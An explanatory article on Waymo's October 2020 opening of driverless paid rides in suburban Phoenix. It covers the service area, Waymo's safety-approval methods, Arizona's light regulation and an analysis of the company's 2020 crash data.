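# Waymo's 2020 opening of fully driverless public rides in Phoenix

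## What did Waymo open in October 2020, and where could the cars drive?

Waymo is the self-driving car company of Alphabet, Google's parent. On 8 October 2020, it began offering the public paid rides with no human driver in the car, in part of the south-eastern suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Customers ordered a Chrysler Pacifica minivan through a phone app and rode in the back. According to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020), Waymo was the first company to sell such trips.

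By then, Waymo had run two kinds of ride in the same suburbs for some time, and much of the confusion about 2020 comes from mixing them up. Most of its cars had a safety driver, a trained person who watches the automated system from the driver's seat and can take over. (Waymo's term is "trained vehicle operator".) The other rides were driverless. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), a company paper, defines a driverless trip as one in which the system controls the car throughout and no human, in the car or remote, is expected to do any of the driving. Remote staff can respond to the car's requests for information, but they do not steer or brake. The automated driving system, which Waymo calls the Waymo Driver, is the hardware and software that do the driving.

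SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation on a scale that runs up to Level 5. At Level 3 the system drives, but a human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures, without relying on a human to step in. If a component breaks, the car must bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside, and Waymo's minivans carried a second computer and backup steering and brakes for this purpose. Waymo chose Level 4 after testing a Level 3 freeway system in 2012 that required the driver to take over at a moment's notice. According to its September 2020 safety report, drivers trusted the system too much and did not watch the road closely enough (Waymo, 2020).

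Unlike a Level 5 system, a Level 4 system has to work only inside its operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds, weather and times for which its engineers designed it. That domain can be tiny, and a shuttle that circles one parking lot on dry afternoons could qualify. The limits of Waymo's domain therefore matter as much as the empty driver's seat in judging what the company had achieved by October 2020.

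### From one ride in Austin to a few hundred riders

Waymo began in 2009 as a project inside Google. Its first driverless trip with a passenger on public roads took place in Austin, Texas, on 20 October 2015. Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone from a park to a doctor's office in the Firefly, a small prototype with a top speed of 25 mph. He had ridden in the project's cars before, in 2012 with a test driver and a police escort and in 2014 in a closed parking lot. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) reports that this time there was no escort, and the engineer who had arranged the ride watched from the sidewalk. When the project became a separate Alphabet company in December 2016, Waymo (2016) presented this single demonstration as the signal that it could turn from basic engineering to offering rides.

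Waymo began carrying regular passengers in April 2017 through its early rider program in Phoenix. It chose these test passengers from local applicants and let them hail its minivans at any hour within an area that Waymo (2017) said was about twice the size of San Francisco. The riders signed non-disclosure agreements, and a safety driver sat in front. By mid-2018 the program had more than 400 riders, according to Waymo (2018).

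Waymo first took the safety drivers out of some minivans in mid-October 2017, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Waymo First to Put Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Roads*, and chief executive John Krafcik announced it in Lisbon on 7 November. Accounts conflict on how many cars ran this way. Korosec (2017), in *Google’s Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*, reported that about 100 minivans were driving around Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, without a test driver. But on the eve of the 2020 launch, Krafcik told reporters that it had taken two years to get three driverless cars running at once in Phoenix, and another year to get to a hundred.

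Krafcik's remark doesn't make clear when the two years began. If they began with the Austin ride, Waymo had three cars on the road in late 2017 and a hundred in late 2018. If they began with the first driverless runs in Chandler, those dates become late 2019 and about the time of the public launch. Neither reading gives a hundred cars in November 2017, and Waymo's mileage practically rules that out. Webb and colleagues give a total of 74,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, another company paper, place 65,000 of those miles after the start of 2019, which leaves about 9,000 for the earlier period. A hundred cars would have averaged only 90 miles each over some fourteen months, while Waymo's whole US fleet was covering more than 24,000 miles a day.

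The error probably comes from the size of the fleet. Waymo had put 100 Pacificas on public roads in early 2017, with 500 more to follow, but in its post on the driverless cars, Waymo (2017) promised only that "a subset of our fleet" would run without a driver. The later of the two counts also fits the other evidence better. Stern's *Waymo Suspends All Operations in Arizona Due to COVID-19*, from March 2020, still described Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel as a rare sight around Phoenix.

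The date when passengers first rode in these cars is also unclear. Korosec (2018), in *Waymo Early Riders Can Hail Actual Driverless Minivans Now*, reported small-scale driverless trips for early riders in March 2018. Bloomberg News says the trips began in the summer of 2019, and in October 2019 Waymo was still emailing early riders that they might "soon" get a car with no driver, according to Engadget's *Waymo is close to offering autonomous rides with no backup driver* (2019). There were probably a few trial trips in 2018 and something closer to a service from the second half of 2019.

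Between those dates, in December 2018, Waymo launched its ride-hailing service, Waymo One. The company had said early that year that it would start a driverless taxi service before the year was out, but at launch every car had an employee in the driver's seat. Axios' *With baby steps, Waymo launches first self-driving taxi service* reported that the first customers were invited from the early rider program and that the service covered the same 100 square miles. Waymo said customers could ride in Chandler, Tempe, Mesa and Gilbert.

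By early 2020, Waymo had two groups of passengers in Phoenix. About 1,500 people used Waymo One and always had a safety driver. A few hundred early riders, who were under secrecy agreements, sometimes got a car without one, and the app told them in advance, according to Highways Magazine's *Waymo says that completely driverless vehicles are on the way*. Schwall and colleagues put the two services together at 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, 5 to 10 percent of them driverless, which works out to between 50 and 200 driverless rides a week.

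### The pandemic and the terms of 8 October

On Tuesday 17 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread in the United States, Waymo stopped all Phoenix rides with safety drivers, who shared the air in the minivan with passengers. It kept the driverless rides going and even recommended them on health grounds, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Pauses Most Operations in Response to COVID-19* reported. On Friday 20 March, Waymo suspended everything in Arizona. Stern quotes its statement, which expressly includes the driverless trips of the early rider program. The first suspension was to run until 7 April but lasted longer. Test cars returned to the roads on 11 May, but Waymo left passenger rides for a later stage, according to its *Resuming our driving operations in Phoenix*.

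*Waymo to launch fully driverless service to the public* (2020), a Washington Post story reprinted in The Nation, correctly states that Waymo shut its service down because of the pandemic. Several other reports from October 2020 get this wrong. Bloomberg News wrote that in March Waymo had paused passenger trips except those without safety drivers, which was true for only three days. Stumpf (2020), in *Waymo Now Offers Driverless Taxi Rides to the Public in Phoenix*, went further and wrote that driverless rides had remained available. The 8 October launch ended nearly seven months without rides for Waymo One customers, and the service that returned was different from the one that had shut down.

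Waymo (2020) announced that the rides would open first to existing Waymo One customers, who could bring friends and family. Nobody had to sign a secrecy agreement, so passengers could film their rides and post the videos. New customers joined a waiting list and were to get access through the app "over the next several weeks". When the service became fully public is disputed. Riders had to wear masks, which Waymo checked with cameras inside the car.

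Bloomberg News wrote that customers could hail a minivan from a fleet of more than 300, but Associated Press' *Waymo removing backup drivers from its autonomous vehicles* (2020) reported that Waymo would not disclose how many driverless vehicles the public could use. The 300 figure probably covers the whole Phoenix fleet, and the number carrying passengers on a given day may have been much lower. Krafcik admitted he worried about whether the company could meet demand.

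Every one of these rides was driverless, up from at most a tenth before the pandemic. The share rose because of a pandemic precaution rather than advances in the technology. Waymo was still fitting its minivans with partitions between the front row and the passenger cabin to keep safety drivers and riders from infecting each other. Until it finished, it would not let passengers into a car with a safety driver, so it could sell only driverless rides. Krafcik expected this to last "several weeks, perhaps a month or more", after which safety drivers would return to some of the cars.

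The service area shrank on launch day from about 100 square miles to about 50 because of the same unfinished partitions. Waymo had approved driverless operation in only part of its Phoenix territory. Safety drivers had covered the rest, and without them Waymo offered no service there. The smaller area does not seem to have been new. In its announcement, Waymo mentions a year of driverless rides across an area larger than the city of San Francisco, which has about 47 square miles of land. On those figures, the launch changed who could ride in a driverless car but left the area those cars covered about the same.

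### The operational design domain

According to Schwall and colleagues, the cars drove without a human driver in the East Valley, the south-eastern part of the Phoenix area, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. They drove at all times of day and night, but not in bad weather, including heavy rain and dust storms.

On the map, this meant parts of Chandler, Tempe and Mesa. Crowe (2020), in *Waymo driverless robotaxi service expanding in Phoenix*, names only those three. Tech Brew (2021) adds a part of Gilbert, the next suburb to the east, and so does The Robot Report's *Waymo Launches World’s First Robotaxi Service Without Safety Drivers*. Gilbert certainly belonged to the older 100-square-mile area, and the disagreement may come down to a strip along the boundary. Wrangler News' *My 90 minutes with Waymo* (2022), from a local paper, describes the service map as a long, imperfect rectangle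 with Kyrene Road or Rural Road as its western edge. (The same article gives the area a "50-mile radius", surely a slip for 50 square miles, since such a circle would take in nearly 8,000.)

The service area left out much of greater Phoenix. The speed limit kept the cars off the freeways, which people rely on to travel any distance in such a spread-out metropolis. The area also excluded central Phoenix and the main airport, Sky Harbor. Waymo's public driverless service reached the airport only in 2022, when Waymo (2022) announced a much larger Phoenix area. Stumpf calculated that the original 50 square miles covered roughly 8 percent of greater Phoenix. The plan in 2017 had been to grow to about 600 square miles, but even in 2023, when Waymo (2023) reported an area nearly four times the original, the total was 180.

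Within the boundary, the driving was easier than in most American cities. Korosec describes suburbs with "near-perfect grids", homes and big-box stores. Streets that meet at right angles give a long view of crossing traffic, and the same few types of intersection recur. The climate is dry, so the cars lost few hours to rain and none to snow. Waymo also knew the area very well. It had tested Pacificas in Chandler since 2016, and it builds three-dimensional maps of the curbs, lane markings, crosswalks and traffic lights before its cars drive anywhere. In 2019 alone, its cars covered 6.1 million miles in this domain with safety drivers aboard.

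Still, these were ordinary roads with other traffic. A vehicle has more than three times as much kinetic energy at 45 mph as at 25 mph, the top speed of the Firefly in Austin. The cars also had to turn left across oncoming lanes and merge among drivers who did not always make room. The Day's *Waymo launches nation's first commercial self-driving taxis* reports that in 2018, when safety drivers were still aboard, one of the minivans put on its left blinker three times before a black Honda let it in. The Phoenix area also gets flash floods and haboobs, walls of dust that can cut visibility sharply. A storm can arrive mid-trip, when refusing new bookings doesn't help the passenger already on the road. Waymo (2019) explained that its cars monitor for sudden extreme weather and, if it becomes bad enough, come to a safe stop until conditions improve. The passenger would have to wait too, because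 there is nobody in front to take the wheel.

In early 2022, a Wrangler News reporter took an uneventful ride in the area that had been open since October 2020. The reporter entered a pickup point in a south Tempe neighborhood and a destination, got a fare estimate and hailed a car, which arrived seven minutes later. The reporter and a photographer sat in the second row. During the ride, the system repeatedly located the car by matching sensor data to a stored map, identified nearby vehicles and people, predicted where they would go next, and chose the car's path and speed. Passengers could direct the car to pull over early or call a support agent from inside it.

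Someone landing at Sky Harbor in October 2020 could not take a Waymo to Chandler, because customers had to be inside the service area to hail a car. They could not ride from Chandler to the airport either, because the airport was outside the area where the cars were permitted to drive. Customers in the outer half of the old Waymo One area temporarily lost service. In February 2020 they could have booked a ride across their own neighborhood with a safety driver in front, but in October, with the partitions still unfinished, they could not book one at all.

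## How did Waymo decide that the cars could run without a safety driver?

Waymo made the decision itself, using a procedure it had designed. The fullest account of that procedure is the company's paper *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, by Webb and colleagues. Waymo calls such a decision a readiness determination. Each one covers a particular version of the automated driving system, in a particular vehicle, for one use and one operational design domain. Waymo had to make a new determination for a software upgrade, a major hardware change, a much larger domain or the removal of the safety driver. According to the paper, Waymo examined the last of these in the greatest detail.

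Waymo had to predict how its cars would perform without a safety driver, using tests of components, simulations and supervised driving. Serious crashes are too rare for a company to prove a car safe just by driving it and counting crashes. Webb and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that such proof would take hundreds of millions of miles, perhaps billions. By September 2020, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million, nearly all of them with a safety driver.

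The prediction had to meet a standard that automotive engineers call the absence of unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, a later Waymo paper (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), takes its definitions from an international standard, ISO 26262. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable if it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition allows for some crashes but doesn't set a number, so someone has to judge how many are acceptable.

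### What happens when the brakes fail

Webb and colleagues divide Waymo's safety work into three layers: hardware, driving behavior and operations. The hardware layer starts with the minivan, which had the top federal crash rating, a measure mainly of how well a vehicle protects its occupants. Waymo then had to add equipment to do what a safety driver would do when something broke.

If the brakes fail at 45 mph, the highest speed limit in the Phoenix domain, the driver of an ordinary car can still push harder on the pedal or steer to the shoulder. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by its probability, severity and controllability, and a fault that a driver can easily control gets a lower rating. They can't lower the rating for that reason when nobody is at the wheel.

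At 45 mph the car travels 66 feet every second, so it first has to notice the fault quickly. According to Waymo's September 2020 safety report, the system runs thousands of checks a second, and if the main brakes fail, a backup system takes over and can stop the car by itself. The steering has two motors with separate controllers and power supplies. Waymo also duplicated the wiring that carries control messages, so that one bad connector would not prevent the car from pulling over.

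The system then chooses where to stop by comparing the risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place, given the traffic and the extent of the failure. After a mild fault, the car can drive to a side street and wait for roadside assistance. After a total failure, low-level computers apply the brakes wherever the car is. Waymo's engineers tested the brakes and steering, with and without faults, on closed courses and in rigs that connect real components to a simulated vehicle.

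A sudden stop in traffic is dangerous too, as an incident on the day of the public launch showed. At about 11:30 that morning, a Waymo minivan with a safety driver aboard was driving itself in the middle lane of Chandler Boulevard when it displayed a message like "stop recommended" and braked without warning. A pickup behind it, traveling at the 45 mph limit, swerved and clipped the minivan. Nobody was hurt. Stern took these details in *Angry Residents, Abrupt Stops* from police reports, which do not identify the fault that made the minivan brake. Waymo told him that its cars are designed to slow down and stop when they have a technical problem.

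### Testing how the system drives

Engineers can specify how a brake should perform and measure whether it does. Driving is harder to test, because other road users can behave in endless ways. Waymo judged the software on its ability to avoid crashes, complete trips without a human driver and obey the rules of the road.

Waymo began with hazard analysis. In one common method, engineers start from a bad outcome, such as hitting a pedestrian, and trace back everything that could cause it. In another, they start from a single failure and follow its consequences. Both can miss accidents in which every component works as specified but the components interact badly. To find those, Waymo also used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, and it devised another method for its own driving software. Each hazard the engineers found led to a safety requirement that later tests would check.

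Next, Waymo tested the software in specific scenarios. Engineers took some from road logs, staged others on a closed course and built the rest in a simulator. For a left turn across traffic, they might add more oncoming lanes, block the car's view with a truck or shorten the green light, then generate hundreds of variations by computer. At Castle, Waymo's test track in California, people jumped out of portable toilets beside the road and threw stacks of paper in front of the sensors. (The September safety report puts the number of simulation scenarios developed at Castle at more than 20,000 on one page and more than 40,000 on another, probably because an old passage survived the update.)

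One set of scenarios tested whether the car could avoid a collision by braking or swerving at once when another road user created the danger. Waymo ran thousands of these in simulation, many involving pedestrians or cyclists, and compared the car's results with those of a modelled human driver in the same scenarios. It based the model's reaction time, braking and steering on recordings of people driving in real traffic. A more alert modelled driver makes the test harder to pass. The system does worse than this benchmark if, for example, a car pulls out of a driveway and the modelled human would have stopped in time but the Waymo would not.

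Scenario tests also cover only the situations that engineers thought to include. To check for gaps, Waymo ran what it calls simulated deployments, which estimate how the system would perform without a safety driver in a given domain. In one version, engineers replay logs of past drives with new software in control, which is fast enough to cover millions of miles a day. However, the new software may brake where the old software did not, and the recorded traffic cannot react, so the simulator has to predict what the other drivers would have done. In the other version, the car drives on public roads with a safety driver, and engineers simulate only what would have happened after each takeover. This version is slower but more credible, because the software was driving almost all of the time.

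From these exercises, Waymo estimated collision rates at each level of severity and measured unfinished trips and compliance with road rules. It compared the collision rates with a benchmark for human drivers, the "nominal safe driver", which it adjusted to each domain. Waymo considered the standard driving test too low a bar because it covers only basic skills in normal traffic. It also thought that comparing the system only with drunk or distracted drivers would be too easy.

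Webb and colleagues admit that this comparison is uncertain. Crash data are hard to match to a particular set of roads and conditions, databases record severity in different ways, and there is little information on the worst crashes. Waymo's benchmark was therefore probably weakest for the worst crashes, even though Waymo gave them the most weight.

### What remote staff could do

According to Webb and colleagues, Waymo's remote staff could not take over and drive the cars, although some press reports said they could. When the system encountered something unexpected, it could contact Waymo's fleet response team, and a staff member could confirm what the sensors had detected or provide context. The staff member could also tell the car to pull over and wait, for example because of a road closure far ahead, but the system carried out the maneuver itself.

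The system also did not depend on remote assistance for anything urgent. The cars did not need a constant data connection to operate safely, and a person answering questions over a cellular network would be too slow to prevent a crash. In the braking example, remote staff could do little until the car had stopped. They could still make a situation more dangerous by giving the system wrong information, and Waymo analyzed the hazards of remote assistance with the same method it used for interactions between components.

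The operations layer also covered how Waymo handled safety problems. Before Waymo released new software, a risk management program ranked the known problems and assigned teams to fix them. After the release, a field safety program gathered reports from employees, riders, suppliers and the public. Engineers were on call day and night and could restrict part or all of the fleet. If Chrysler recalled the minivan, for example, a committee would decide whether to limit its use until a repair was available.

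Some of the most useful reports could come from people outside the cars. Stern describes a cyclist who told police that a Waymo with nobody at the wheel accelerated through a turn as if it had not detected him. He said it would have hit him if he hadn't stopped. An officer noted that someone would contact Waymo, but the police did not investigate.

### From test results to approval

Before each launch, Waymo set performance criteria for that specific domain, vehicle and use. It expressed them as rates and focused most on severe events. As a hypothetical example, one criterion might cap the predicted number of injury crashes per million miles, with a much lower cap for crashes likely to kill someone. Waymo then compared the system's predicted performance with each criterion separately.

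Webb and colleagues give no formula for turning those results into a yes or no. Engineers and safety specialists weighed them together and judged whether any unreasonable risk remained. If the system was not ready, Waymo delayed the step while it dealt with the critical problems. Questions that needed senior management, including some about upcoming launches, went to the Waymo Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. Some of the executives accountable for safety decisions were therefore also responsible for getting the product out. Webb and colleagues mention no outside members.

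After approval, Waymo followed a policy it called "purposeful gradualism". It started with a small area and few trips, and expanded once the cars had performed as expected. Because Waymo owned the fleet, it could change the software or withdraw the cars immediately, which a manufacturer that has sold its cars to the public cannot easily do.

Starting small limits the harm if the predictions are wrong, but it also limits what the company can learn. Cars that injured someone once every million miles on average would still have about a 93 percent chance of completing 74,000 miles, Waymo's driverless total before the launch, without injuring anyone.

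Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations*, a post from later that October, confirms that the company used these methods before it opened the service to the public. But since the launch mainly changed who could ride, the harder decisions probably came earlier, when Waymo first removed safety drivers in 2017 and when it began regular driverless trips in 2019. Webb and colleagues do not describe the individual reviews. Krafcik told the Financial Times in January 2021 that the work was "an extraordinary grind" and a bigger challenge than putting a rocket into orbit, because the cars had to drive safely "over and over and over again". He did not say in that remark what evidence persuaded the company to go ahead.

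### What outsiders could check

Waymo published its methods for approving driverless rides on 30 October 2020, 22 days after the service opened, so people who rode in the first weeks could not have read them. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that the framework came out "ahead of launching" the Phoenix service, but the October 2020 post contradicts this, since it describes the public as already riding. Waymo had released a safety report in September, before the launch, but it explained only the equipment and the types of tests, and not how Waymo reached its decision.

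Even after 30 October, outsiders could not repeat the assessment. Waymo kept its collision-avoidance scenarios and metrics proprietary and did not publish the thresholds the system had to meet. It disclosed that it compared its software with a modelled human driver, but not how quickly that driver reacted or how often the software had to match it. Stern reported in March 2021 that Waymo also refused to release figures on how often safety drivers in the Phoenix area had to take over. Waymo did report such figures to California.

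Waymo explained its reasoning better in later papers. The 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues describes how the company builds a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use, with evidence for each claim. The 2020 paper had described the methods that produce the evidence. The 2023 paper added a way to test whether the evidence and the argument were credible, partly to guard against collecting only favorable results. It is, in its own words, "a methods paper, not a results paper" and does not include the safety case itself.

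*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a release. Several develop ideas from 2020, such as collision-avoidance tests and predicted crash rates. Another applies directly to incidents like the one on Chandler Boulevard. It sets target rates for improper stops, slowdowns and stranded cars, and estimates how much they contribute to collisions. The paper also makes the approval process clearer. Specialists report on each criterion, a steering committee makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. The board can also cap the fleet's mileage and divide it among cities.

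Waymo may not have applied the same twelve criteria in October 2020. Favarò and colleagues describe the company's internal use of them as "reasonably stable", but write that the underlying methods went through several revisions. They still leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure.

### What Arizona required

Arizona did not check Waymo's evidence either. In December 2016, the state's transportation department advertised that companies needed no special permits or licenses to test self-driving cars there, according to Phoenix New Times. Waymo first ran cars without a safety driver under this policy, in October 2017. Governor Doug Ducey tightened the policy on 1 March 2018 with Executive Order 2018-04. The order required companies that wanted to run cars with nobody inside to send the transportation department a written statement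 that the cars met the state's requirements, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safe Testing Regulations*.

The vehicles had to comply with federal safety standards and state traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system failed, as Digital Watch's *Arizona and California allow fully autonomous cars on public roads* explains. They also needed registration and insurance. The order did not require a state driving test or a review of the company's safety data. Federal standards did not fill the gap, because they covered the construction of the minivan, and the federal regulator had not yet proposed any for automated driving. (The Arizona Daily Star reported that the order also made the regulator's voluntary guidelines compulsory, but the governor's announcement, which Yuma News Now reprinted, does not mention them.)

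The order did let police cite the company if a car with nobody at the wheel broke a traffic law. The state's *Law Enforcement Protocol for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) also required companies to explain how officers could reach a support specialist, tell whether a car was driving itself and tow it safely. California used a formal application for driverless testing, which Waymo submitted in April 2018 (Waymo, 2018).

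In early 2020, an Arizona legislator proposed that the state develop a testing standard. The bill, the Arizona State Legislature's *HB 2340*, listed only privacy protections and training for operators, passengers and emergency crews, and did not specify a test of how well the cars drove. The executive order still governed driverless cars in March 2021, according to *HB 2813*, a bill summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. That bill then wrote much of the order into law, including the written statement.

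To satisfy the 2018 order, Waymo had to declare that its cars met these conditions. Its other communications with the state were much longer. In *Communications with Waymo*, a public records request, Business Insider reporter Rapier (2018) asked the transportation department for its exchanges with the company about the taxi program. The department found about 900 pages but did not say in its reply whether they included any test results.

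## Did the safety evidence support the decision?

The evidence Waymo published in October 2020 only partly supported the decision. It was enough to justify a small service, but it did not show that the cars were safer than human drivers. Most of it is in the crash-data paper by Schwall and colleagues, which came out with the methods paper on 30 October. The crash-data paper covers driving up to 30 September, so Waymo could have known these results when it opened the service eight days later.

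Schwall and colleagues counted every contact between a Waymo minivan and anything else in the Phoenix operational design domain, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car. They used 6.1 million miles that the system drove in 2019 with a safety driver aboard, and left out such miles from 2020 because the pandemic had changed the traffic. Driverless miles were much scarcer, with only 65,000 from January 2019 to September 2020. (The 74,000 in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* is a running total that probably includes earlier miles.)

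### From a takeover to a predicted collision

A safety driver who takes over may prevent a crash, so counting only real collisions would make the system look safer than it was. Waymo therefore used counterfactual simulation, a computer reconstruction of what would have happened if the driver had left the system in control.

The reconstruction starts at the disengagement, the moment when automated driving switches off. Engineers give the simulator the car's position, heading, speed and acceleration, along with its sensor recordings, and let the driving software continue for a few seconds. For this paper, they used the software version that was in the car that day, because they had already used the same incidents to improve newer versions. They check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. If it doesn't, they record no contact. If it does, they replace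 the other road user's recorded movements with those of a modelled human, who reacts after a delay and can brake or swerve within physical limits. If the two still touch, the engineers estimate the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

Schwall and colleagues give an example of why they need the modelled human. A Waymo slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind never has to brake. If a simulation keeps the Waymo slowing but simply replays the following car's recorded motion, that car would hit the Waymo, although a real driver would probably have slowed too.

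The result depends on how quickly the modelled human reacts. Waymo calibrated the model on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions, but the model gives only one response to each situation, while a real driver looking at a phone may not brake at all. Waymo also kept the model proprietary, so outsiders could not try slower reaction times.

Waymo brought in the modelled human only after it had found an overlap, so the model could remove a predicted collision but never add one. If a safety driver took over and sounded the horn, and another driver swerved away, the recording would show the other car well clear of the Waymo. The simulation would then find no contact, even if the other driver would not have swerved without the warning. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some predicted collisions might not have happened, and that some disengagements they cleared might have ended in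 a collision.

In simulation, more than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no contact. The other 27 led to simulated contact, so there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements in all, or at least one every 230 miles. Waymo refused to release takeover figures for Phoenix, but this gives a minimum for disengagements of every kind. Only a tiny fraction were related to safety. Still, if the simulator had wrongly predicted no contact in one disengagement in a thousand, it would have missed about as many collisions as it predicted.

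### The 47 contacts

Of the 47 contacts, 20 actually happened and 27 occurred only in simulation. In two of the 20, the safety driver had taken over but failed to prevent the collision, and the simulator predicted a somewhat worse collision without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted those two by their simulated outcome, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated | Airbag-level events |
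|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Angled (one car crosses or turns into the other's path) | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the Waymo | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** | **8** |

Schwall and colleagues expected no injury from 30 of the 47 contacts. The other 17 each carried at least a 10 percent chance of a minor injury, and eight of those set off an airbag or would have. None reached the severe or life-threatening grades, although one simulated crash, in which a car turned left across the Waymo's path at a traffic signal, came close.

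The only driverless collision happened in September 2020. The Waymo was slowing down on a straight road when another car hit it from behind, hard enough to set off the other car's front airbags.

Safety drivers prevented nearly all the angled collisions, which occurred only in simulation. They prevented few of the rear-end contacts, because a driver waiting at a red light can do little about the car behind. Angled collisions are also more dangerous, accounting for 24 percent of fatal crashes on comparable American roads, compared with 5 percent for rear-end collisions. Without safety drivers, Waymo could therefore expect a more dangerous mix of crashes than its cars had actually experienced.

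In 6.1 million miles, no Waymo vehicle left the road, hit a fixed object or ran into a pedestrian or cyclist, even in simulation. Such crashes make up about 60 percent of fatal crashes on comparable roads. This was encouraging, but the sample was small. Waymo's later benchmarks suggest that human drivers would have had only about one single-vehicle crash with an airbag deployment over the same distance.

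### Other people's mistakes

According to Schwall and colleagues, nearly every event involved an error or traffic violation by someone else, including all eight that were severe enough to trigger airbags. One driver was on the wrong side of the road, another ran a red light at 36 mph, and a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign. These details suggest that the software mostly obeyed the rules, but they do not show that the collisions were unavoidable, since a safety driver avoided the collision in 27 of the 47 cases.

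Schwall and colleagues warn against treating Waymo's safety drivers as average motorists. Waymo chose them for their good driving records and trained them in defensive driving, and their only job was to monitor the driving. But Waymo was removing these same drivers from its cars, so the crashes they prevented are a fair measure of the safety it gave up.

Templeton (2020), in *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, reviewed the incidents soon after the paper appeared and concluded that the software was "not as good as the safety drivers", although he admired Waymo, had once taken its safety-driver training and acknowledged a financial interest. He thought Waymo might share the blame for two simulated sideswipes. In one, its car moved into the path of a car going more than 30 mph over the limit. In the other, it entered a turn lane that another car had joined too early. He noted that in the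 simulated head-on crash, the Waymo car stopped in its lane but the oncoming car still hit it. Schwall and colleagues put the oncoming car's speed at 29 mph but do not explain how the two cars missed each other in reality.

Templeton also asked whether the cars' cautious driving provoked other people's mistakes. In four simulated collisions, someone tried to pass on the right while the Waymo slowed for a right turn. In another case, the Waymo braked almost to a stop in the middle of a left turn and the car behind hit it. Schwall and colleagues concede that the pedestrians and cyclists who ran into stationary Waymos may not have expected them to stop. The abrupt stop on Chandler Boulevard on launch day fits the same pattern, but it happened too late to be included in their data.

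Waymo told Templeton that it had looked for this effect and did not believe it was causing many accidents. Later evidence supports that view. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymos 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human drivers. The study covers only 2021 onward, so it can't rule out a problem with the earlier software.

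### What the numbers could show in 2020

One collision in 65,000 driverless miles is a rate of about 15 per million miles, but a single event is very weak evidence of the underlying rate. The 95 percent range runs from roughly 0.4 to 86 collisions per million miles. If the true rate were below that range, there would be less than a 2.5 percent chance of at least one collision in that distance, and if it were above the range, there would be less than a 2.5 percent chance of one or none.

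Waymo now estimates that human drivers on comparable Phoenix roads have 1.32 airbag-deployment crashes per million miles, counting deployments in any vehicle. An airbag deployed in the September 2020 collision. The driverless miles were therefore compatible with a crash rate anywhere from less than a third of the human rate to about 65 times that rate, so they provided almost no evidence of whether the cars were safer than human drivers.

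The miles with safety drivers are more useful. Eight airbag-level events in 6.1 million miles is about 1.3 per million, almost exactly the human figure. This estimate is rough, with a 95 percent range of about 0.6 to 2.6 even if every simulation was right. The two figures are also not directly comparable. Five of the eight events are simulated, while the human figure comes from real crashes. The human figure also relies on police reports, which miss some crashes, whereas Waymo counted every contact, so the comparison makes Waymo look worse. But Waymo adjusts its human benchmark to the places where it drives now, including the densest parts of Phoenix. Human drivers in the quieter suburbs of 2019 probably crashed less often, so this benchmark may make the older cars look better than they were.

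The data contained almost no information about severe crashes. Waymo's current benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix is 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have a better than even chance of covering 6.1 million miles without one. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge this limit and refer to Waymo's simulated and closed-course tests instead. Waymo later ran its software through reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. A car that keeps to the speed limit and never drinks would not start many of those crashes, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds.

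Templeton estimated that a good driver would have 40 to 60 contacts over the distance Waymo drove, and Waymo had 47. Those figures don't quite support his claim that the 2020 record was superhuman, which he reached by giving Waymo credit for not being at fault.

His argument about acceptable risk is better. He pointed out that states license teenagers after a short road test, though everyone knows they are riskier than adults, and that a small fleet would expose a bad system before it did much harm. Waymo's mileage supports his argument. According to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles*, the company did not reach a million driverless miles until January 2023. At 2.6 airbag-level crashes per million miles, the top of the range above, Waymo would have had only one or two more such crashes than human drivers over that distance. If the simulations were roughly right, Waymo was taking a modest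 risk.

### The record since 2020

Waymo's first million driverless miles, driven in both Phoenix and San Francisco, brought no reported injuries. Waymo counted two collisions serious enough for a federal database of police-reported crashes that require a tow, and 18 less serious contacts. Even this record could have been luck. By Waymo's current benchmark, human drivers would have about a one-in-seven chance of completing a million miles in Phoenix without an injury crash, and a much lower chance in San Francisco.

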